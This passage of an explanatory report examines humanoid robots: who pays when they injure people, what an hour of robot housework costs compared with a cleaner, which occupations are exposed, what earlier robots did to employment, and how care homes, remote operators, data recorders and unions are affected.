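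Compulsory insurance would get money to an injured person sooner. Under Britain's Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, a self-driving car's insurer pays the victim and then tries to recover the money from whoever was responsible. For robots, the main difficulty is that insurers can't yet price the risk and might refuse cover or charge far too much. Enforcement would be relatively easy, since a maker could require proof of insurance before activating a robot.

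A compensation fund could pay injured people when the liable companies are insolvent or no longer exist. The EU directive allows countries to use funds in these cases, preferably without public money. Young robot companies could close while people they injured still need treatment. Embodied, which made Moxie, announced in December 2024 that it was closing. A girl burned by a robot at four may still need surgery at fourteen, when the robot's maker may be gone. If a flat levy on every robot finances the fund, safe makers pay as much per robot as dangerous ones. A levy that rises with each maker's injuries per hour of use would mostly fix this, once there are enough hours of use to measure the rate.

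These proposals are largely compatible. The most promising combination is probably strict liability for the maker, compulsory insurance so that it can pay, and a small fund for victims whose robot's maker is insolvent. The maker could then recover part of the money from an operator's employer or an owner who had been careless, and the girl would not have to wait for that claim to be settled.

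## What happens to physical work

An American household that pays a cleaner $17 an hour for ten hours a week spends nearly $9,000 a year. Insurance against injuries might add only a few hundred dollars to the cost of a robot. Whether a humanoid can compete with the cleaner depends on the cost of its skills and its body. The cost of teaching a skill is spread across all the robots that use it, but every robot adds its own costs for the body, battery, repairs and supervision.

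### When a skill is software

Suppose a maker spends $2 million teaching its robots to clean a bathroom, including demonstrations, computing and safety tests. That comes to $2,000 per robot if 1,000 robots receive the skill, and $20 if 100,000 do. Sending one more copy costs almost nothing, and the last robot to get the update should clean as well as the first. People can't copy skills this way, so each new electrician typically needs an apprenticeship of four or five years, no matter how many electricians the country already has.

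A copied skill works only on a robot with a compatible body, so a robot with different hands needs more training. Any fault in the skill is copied too.

A single-purpose machine, such as a dishwasher, has its skill built into the hardware. An owner who also wants clean laundry has to buy a washing machine, and neither machine is likely to do much more in five years than it does today. A humanoid can learn a new chore without new hardware. But it does only one chore at a time, and if a knee motor fails, it can't do any of them. Dishwashers are cheap and reliable, so most households with a humanoid will probably keep their dishwasher and have the robot load it.

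Another reason companies want general-purpose robots is that conventional ones take a lot of engineering to install. *How exposed is work to robotics?* (Sartor, Seamans and Thompson, 2026) lists deployment cost, integration time and programming skill as major barriers that physical AI is expected to lower. So far it has done so only partly, since one bracket-sorting job at Mercedes still took weeks of training.

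Renting also lowers the buyer's risk. The logistics company GXO plans to rent up to 1,000 of Apptronik's Apollo humanoids over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026). GXO employs roughly 150,000 people, so even 1,000 robots would equal less than 1% of its workforce.

### What an hour of robot housework costs

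NEO's rental price allows a rough comparison with a cleaner's wage. The cost of one hour's worth of finished work is

$$C = \frac{R/H + E + qw}{p\,s}$$

Here $R$ is the monthly rent, $H$ is the hours the robot works in a month, and $E$ is the cost of electricity per hour. A remote operator helps for a share $q$ of the time and costs $w$ an hour. The robot completes a share $p$ of its chores and works at $s$ times a person's speed.

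1X's NEO rents for $499 a month, or $4.16 an hour if it works for four hours a day on a single charge. eWeek's *1X NEO Humanoid Robot Offers Home Chore Help* puts electricity at less than $1 a day, which adds at most 25 cents an hour. An operator who helps 15% of the time at $20 an hour adds $3, bringing the total to $7.41 per working hour. If the robot completes 56% of its chores, as Figure's robot did in 30 unfamiliar homes, and works as fast as a person, an hour of finished work costs about $13.

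The table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Starting value | New value | Cost per finished hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed compared with a person | Equal | One half | $26 |
| Speed compared with a person | Equal | One fifth | $66 |
| Operator's share of the time | 15% | 50% | $26 |
| Operator's share of the time | 15% | None | $8 |
| Working hours per month | 120 | 60 | $21 |
| Operator's cost per hour | $20 | $2 | $8 |
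| Chores completed | 56% | 99% | $7 |

The result depends most on the robot's speed, and the least realistic starting assumption is that it works as fast as a person. Figure's robot folded towels at perhaps a fifth of a practised person's speed. At half a person's speed, $889 a month for rent, electricity and an operator buys the equivalent of about 34 hours of human work.

According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, median pay in May 2024 was about $17 an hour for housekeeping cleaners and $30 for electricians and plumbers. Cleaning agencies charge more than the wage, often $30 to $50 an hour, to cover travel, insurance and management. A half-speed NEO would therefore cost more than a cleaner the household employs directly, but perhaps less than an agency.

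Several things could change this comparison. Figure's 56% counts only finished chores, though a nearly finished one saves the owner most of the effort. The calculation also includes the cost of an operator, but Figure's robots worked without one, and an operator's help should raise the completion rate. But somebody has to finish the failed chores, and a $200 monthly repair visit would add $1.67 to the cost of each working hour. 1X might also pay the operators out of the rent, which would lower the customer's cost but not the cost of providing the service.

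Even a cheap robot would save almost nothing on most electrical and plumbing work, despite the higher pay in those trades, because its chance of finishing the job is close to zero.

Makers would also have to build far more humanoids before cleaners' employment changed much. If all 38,000 shipped in the first nine months of 2026 cleaned homes at half speed, they would do the work of about 8,000 full-time cleaners. The United States alone has more than 800,000 housekeeping cleaners.

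### Which tasks are exposed

| Work | More exposed | Less exposed | What holds robots back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cleaning | Tidying, carrying, wiping open surfaces | Scrubbing around taps, dusting fragile things | Dexterity; some clients want a person they know |
| Laundry | Loading machines, folding towels | Buttons, delicate fabrics, stains | Dexterity |
| Elder care | Fetching, restocking, collecting linen | Washing, lifting, feeding, company | Safety; many residents want a person |
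| Warehouse handling | Moving boxes, packing uniform goods | Mixed, soft or damaged goods | Speed and reliability |
| Construction | Carrying, sweeping, holding boards | Fitting work in cramped or changing spaces | Dexterity, balance, responsibility for safety |
| Electrical and plumbing | Carrying, drilling, pulling cable | Finding faults, making and testing connections | Dexterity, licensing, sign-off |

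In practice, humanoids come to warehouses first, because managers can arrange the building around the robot and customers don't care who packs the box. But there they compete with conveyor belts and wheeled carts, which are often faster. Similarly, a commercial laundry that folds thousands of identical towels can buy a folding machine, so a humanoid makes more sense in a home with mixed washing.

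Robots may at first reduce cleaners' hours rather than eliminate their jobs. A family that had a cleaner for four hours a week might keep her for two, to clean the bathroom and windows. She would lose half her pay from that family and be left with the hardest part of the work.

Some clients would rather have a machine than a stranger help them use the toilet, though they may still want a person with them at lunch.

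### Licences and sign-off

Most American states license electricians and plumbers. To get a licence, a person must train and pass an exam, and they can lose it for bad work. A robot can't hold a licence, so a licensed electrician would have to take responsibility for the wiring it installs, test the circuit and deal with the inspector. In Britain, only engineers on the Gas Safe Register may legally fit a gas boiler for a customer.

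These rules slow automation without preventing it. If a robot drills the holes, pulls the cable and holds up the light fitting, one electrician can finish more jobs in a day with fewer helpers. Some states cap the number of apprentices each qualified electrician may supervise, and will have to decide whether a robot counts towards the cap. Many states also let homeowners do their own wiring with a permit and an inspection. A homeowner might argue that this exemption covers her robot's work, and legislators would be wise to settle this before robots can do the wiring.

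Electricians also learn the trade by working as helpers. A firm that gives the carrying and drilling to a robot may keep all its electricians but take on fewer apprentices. The effect on employment would look small for years, until the qualified electricians retired.

### Exposure scores and forecasts

Two studies from autumn 2026 estimate which jobs robots could affect. *What work can robots do?* (2026), by the AI company Anthropic, rates what robots can do today across some 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks, as reported by 최 (2026) in *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*. Physical tasks take up 46% of American working hours. Robots can do 74% of that work, mostly in limited settings such as an assembly line designed for them.

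Anthropic finds that robots are cost-competitive with people for only 0.3% of job tasks. For example, 최 reports that a robot with cameras can weld, but that also automating the surrounding work, such as moving large parts, climbing ladders and checking quality, would cost about five times as much as human labour. The cost comparison is much more favourable to robots in packaging, because they can do 97% of the tasks.

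Anthropic estimates that robots will take 40 years to become cost-competitive for 10% of working hours if their prices keep falling at their past rate, about 3% a year. That is a 70% drop in total, which would take under 12 years if prices fell by 10% a year instead. The forecast therefore depends heavily on a price trend from earlier robots, and makers of humanoids are only beginning to produce in volume. Lower prices alone might not change much at first, though, since a further 20% cut would raise the cost-competitive share to only 0.8% of working hours.

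Sartor and colleagues estimated how exposed 774 occupations are to robots. They had a language model rate how closely 16 robot capabilities, such as grasping and moving over terrain, relate to 52 human abilities, then weighted the ratings by how much each ability matters in each occupation. By this measure, construction and extraction jobs were the most exposed, followed by farming and transport. Exposure was higher in jobs with lower pay and lower educational requirements.

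These scores assume that robots have the capabilities, and the researchers call the scores an upper bound on where automation could affect work. Airline pilots rank 14th, though few people would take that as a forecast that their work will be automated. The index also adds up the capabilities separately, so it can't represent a task that needs several at once. Removing touch changes the ranking less than removing any other capability, yet a lack of touch may be what stops a robot from starting a nut on a pipe thread.

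Sartor and colleagues place installation and repair well above average, whereas Anthropic finds that robots can do little general repair work even in highly controlled environments. Both can be right, because repairers mostly use abilities that robots lack now but might have one day. Anthropic's measure is more useful to a plumber deciding whether to hire an apprentice this year, while a teenager choosing a trade for the next forty years has more reason to look at the upper bound from Sartor and colleagues.

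Physical trades have seemed relatively protected from AI software. *A theory-based AI automation exposure index* (2025) ranks maintenance, agriculture and construction lowest, and Sartor and colleagues find that exposure to robots and exposure to AI software rank groups of occupations in almost opposite order. Capable robots would remove much of that protection. Anthropic calculates that robots or language models could already do about 80% of job tasks, measured by working time.

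Scores from language models call for some caution. In *How (un)Stable Are LLM Occupational Exposure Scores?*, Yin, Vu and Persico (2026) had three models rate the same tasks for exposure to AI software, and the average scores differed by a factor of 3.6. Sartor and colleagues got nearly the same ranking of occupations from a second model, but they too advise readers to trust the ranking rather than the absolute scores.

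Sellers and investors tend to forecast faster change. The investment bank Morgan Stanley projected in 2025 that about a billion humanoids could be in use by 2050. Rachman and colleagues report that Jie Tan, a robotics director at Google DeepMind, expects robots in daily life within 5 to 10 years, but they call the forecasts of millions or billions of robots "wildly speculative". RethinkX, a group that advocates preparing for rapid disruption, argues in *Why should we think about robots doing tasks instead of jobs* that robots will take over jobs one task at a time, so the early phase will look like help. That is a sensible description of how automation proceeds, but it isn't evidence of how fast.

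Current use gives little support to forecasts of rapid adoption. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that most humanoids are still in laboratories and showrooms. *Robots that walk and talk are coming to car factories* (The Star, 2026) reports that experts also doubt humanoids will make car factories as efficient as their proponents claim.

### What earlier robots did to employment

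*Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020), the best-known study of industrial robots, compared 722 local labour markets in the United States between 1990 and 2007. A town with many car factories was more exposed to robots than one with many hospitals, because carmakers bought many of the robots. The study used the spread of robots through the same industries in Europe to separate the effect of the technology from troubles specific to American industries. One more robot per 1,000 workers lowered the share of people in work by about 0.2 percentage points and wages by about 0.4%.

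An early draft estimated that up to six jobs were lost per robot, and that number still appears in articles such as Center for Jobs' *Evidence That Robots Are Winning the Race for American Jobs* (2026). The published estimate for the whole country is roughly half as large, because cheaper goods from the towns with robots benefit people elsewhere.

Later research is divided. Acemoglu et al. (2025) list several studies that find harm to production workers or to people with less education. They also cite a French study that found gains even for unskilled production workers, and a Finnish one that found no harm to low-skilled workers. The results differ partly because researchers count different things. The French study used investment in equipment, which includes machines that don't automate anything.

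Estimates of how robots affect jobs also depend on whom researchers compare. A firm that buys robots may win orders from its rivals and hire more people, while the rivals lay people off. A study of the buyers alone then finds gains, even though the region as a whole can lose jobs. Acemoglu et al. therefore followed individual workers in the Netherlands and separated those whose tasks robots could do from their colleagues. The first group lost earnings and jobs, while their colleagues gained.

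Robots can harm workers' careers gradually, in ways that job counts can miss. *Robotization and occupational mobility* (Petrova, Schubert and colleagues, 2026) finds that American workers have become much less likely to move into better-paid occupations since 2000, partly because of industrial robots. People who expect to earn less over their lives invest less in housing and education.

None of these estimates applies directly to humanoids. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) warns against carrying them over, because they describe a particular period and kind of machine. An industrial arm replaces a few tasks in a factory, and most of the loss falls on the surrounding town. Humanoids with skills copied from one to another could affect cleaners everywhere at about the same time, so displaced workers would have a harder time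 finding the same work in the next town. But they would first have to become much cheaper and faster.

### Robots in care homes

Research in care homes has found mixed results on whether robots relieve overworked staff. The robots studied are mostly companions, lifting aids and other specialised devices rather than humanoids.

*Robots in Assisted Living Facilities*, a review of 69 studies, found that researchers often cite a shortage of caregivers as their reason for studying robots but seldom examine the effect on caregivers. In 27 of the studies, a researcher, nurse or relative had to help with the robot. When researchers asked staff, some said operating the robot was a burden that added to their work.

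Staff have similar worries about robots that help with toileting. *Comparison of the Physical Care Burden on Formal Caregivers* reports interviews with 73 caregivers and facility staff, of whom 65% were positive about such robots if supportive policies came with them, but 42% thought the robots increased the workload and were hard to use. *Retaining Healthcare Workers* reports that nurses who thought robots let them concentrate on nursing were more satisfied with their jobs, but that the effort of keeping robots running was associated with more time pressure.

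Lifting is the most promising use. *Identification of care tasks for the use of wearable transfer support robots* found that staff at two facilities used wearable lifting robots mainly for the tasks that strain the lower back most. The researchers expect this to reduce back pain and turnover, but they did not measure either. Eggleston, Lee and Iizuka's *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021) found that Japanese nursing homes that adopted robots employed more care workers, many of them on flexible contracts, and had less difficulty keeping staff.

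A humanoid that fetches water and changes linen could help more than a companion robot that needs a nurse beside it. It could also add work if staff had to free it from corners several times a shift. Care homes that try one should measure staff time before and after, including time spent tending the robot.

### Operators, recorders and repairers

Robots also create jobs, many of which a company can locate wherever wages are low. In 2025 the news site Rest of World described workers in Manila who monitored shelf-stocking robots in Japanese convenience stores. Each worker watched about 50 robots and took control through a VR headset when one dropped something. They earned about $250 to $315 a month, less than $2 an hour for full-time work, and some felt dizzy from the headset. These robots are not humanoids, but a home robot's operator would do a similar job.

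At $2 an hour, the operator in the cost calculation adds only 30 cents to the cost of each hour the robot works. Makers therefore have a strong reason to hire abroad, although a longer connection delay makes fine control harder. An operator abroad may control a robot in an American kitchen, but her own country's employment law covers her breaks, her injuries and her right to join a union.

The number of operator jobs depends on how much help the robots need. An operator who spends 15% of her time on each robot can serve nearly seven. If the robots work at half a cleaner's speed and complete 56% of their tasks, those seven do the work of about two cleaners, so one operator's job, possibly in another country, replaces two cleaning jobs. If robots improve until they need help 2% of the time, one operator can serve 50, which would do the work of 14 cleaners at the same speed and completion rate.

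Successful training reduces the need for the people who record training data. In 2024, Tesla advertised for data collectors at $25 to $48 an hour. They had to wear a motion-capture suit and a headset, carry up to 30 pounds and walk for more than seven hours a day. The Los Angeles Times reported in 2025 on workers in southern India who folded towels hundreds of times with a camera strapped to their foreheads and had to delete many recordings because of small mistakes.

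When Figure announced its project to film people in Brookfield's homes, it did not mention paying them. Its dataset grows by about 50,000 hours a day. At $10 an hour, the recordings would cost about $180 million a year, so the company has a strong incentive to look for cheaper contributors. A person who records a chore gets paid once, if at all, while the robot's maker can sell the resulting skill for years. Hollywood actors faced a similar problem with digital copies of themselves, and their union won rules on consent and pay in 2023. People who film themselves doing laundry have no comparable union, and it would be hard to work out how much any one recording contributed to a robot's skill.

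Repair work has to be done near the robots. 1X offers in-home servicing by mobile staff, according to eWeek. Machinery mechanics in factories earn about $30 an hour, so robot repair is probably the best-paid of the new jobs, but a displaced cleaner would need time and money to train for it.

### Sharing a site with robots

Anyone on site should be allowed to stop a humanoid robot without asking permission, for example when it is about to hit someone. Only a trained person should be allowed to restart it, after checking why it stopped. Many car plants already let any assembly worker stop the line by pulling a cord.

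On a building site, a plasterer from one firm may work next to another firm's robot, so the site manager has to show everybody where the robot's stop button is and what happens when someone presses it. The robot may crouch or fall, so workers need to know to keep clear of it. If an employer counts stops against a worker's output, workers will learn not to press the button.

EU rules protect workers who leave their post because of serious and imminent danger. American law protects refusal to work more narrowly, generally when a worker reasonably fears death or serious injury and there is no time to get an inspection. Neither rule gives workers a general say over whether their employer adds a robot to the team.

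Unions want a say in the use of robots at work. Hyundai, which controls Boston Dynamics, plans to use the Atlas humanoid in its factories. In June 2026, Hyundai's South Korean workers voted 92% in favour of authorising a strike and demanded a veto over robots, according to Stan (2026), in *Hyundai robot strike*. They walked out in July, as Carscoops' *The AI Robots Won't Strike, So Hyundai's Workers Did It First* (2026) reports. Pearl (2026), in *A South Korean Labor Union Is in Revolt Over Robots*, interprets their position as a request for a deal to cushion job losses rather than an attempt to keep robots out permanently. The demand for a veto is consistent with that interpretation, because a union could agree not to use its veto in return for such a deal.

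The United Auto Workers, the American car workers' union, wants a share of the gains from robots, according to Carscoops' *The UAW Says AI Robots Are Coming For Auto Jobs* (2026). One way to share those gains is a 32-hour week at full pay, which the union demanded in 2023. Carscoops' *GM Added 50 Robots To A Plant* (2026) reports that GM added the robots just after laying off more than 1,000 people at the plant. Fifty robots can't do the work of 1,000 people, so something else must explain most of the layoffs, but the timing makes it easy to see why the union wants an agreement in advance.

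Cleaners and home carers are in a weaker bargaining position. Many work alone in private homes, often without a union, and a household that rents a robot doesn't have to negotiate with anyone.

### Labour shortages and displacement

The case for using robots to relieve labour shortages is strongest in elder care. Japan's health ministry estimated in 2024 that the country would need 570,000 more care workers by 2040 than it had in 2022. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry food and laundry, so the staff have time to talk to residents. Nobody loses a job in that scenario, because the robots do work that would otherwise go undone or exhaust the staff.

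The shortage of care workers is partly due to low pay. American home care aides earn about $17 an hour for work that often injures their backs, and more people would presumably do it for $25. If robots fill the vacancies instead, managers have less reason to raise wages. Managers also decide how to use the time robots save, and a care home under financial pressure could cut a shift rather than let staff spend longer with residents.

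The argument about displacement rests on who does the exposed work. Anthropic finds that exposed workers are more likely to be male, less educated and lower paid, and that over the past 50 years wages and employment fell more in jobs that were more exposed to robots. This doesn't prove that robots were the cause, because trade and other changes affected many of the same jobs. Still, people with low pay and few savings can least afford to retrain, and once enough robots are in place, they could have little warning because a new skill can reach a whole fleet overnight.

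Mass displacement is unlikely in the next few years because the robots are slow and there are few of them. In care homes, robots that fetch and carry seem more likely to fill vacancies than to replace staff. Warehouse packers have more reason to worry, since robots can already do most of their tasks and their employers can redesign the building to suit the robots. Wages would be an early sign of which is happening in a given occupation. If employers are using robots because they can't find staff, pay should hold up as the robots arrive. If pay stagnates and employers stop hiring beginners, the robots are probably replacing people, even if nobody has yet been laid off.
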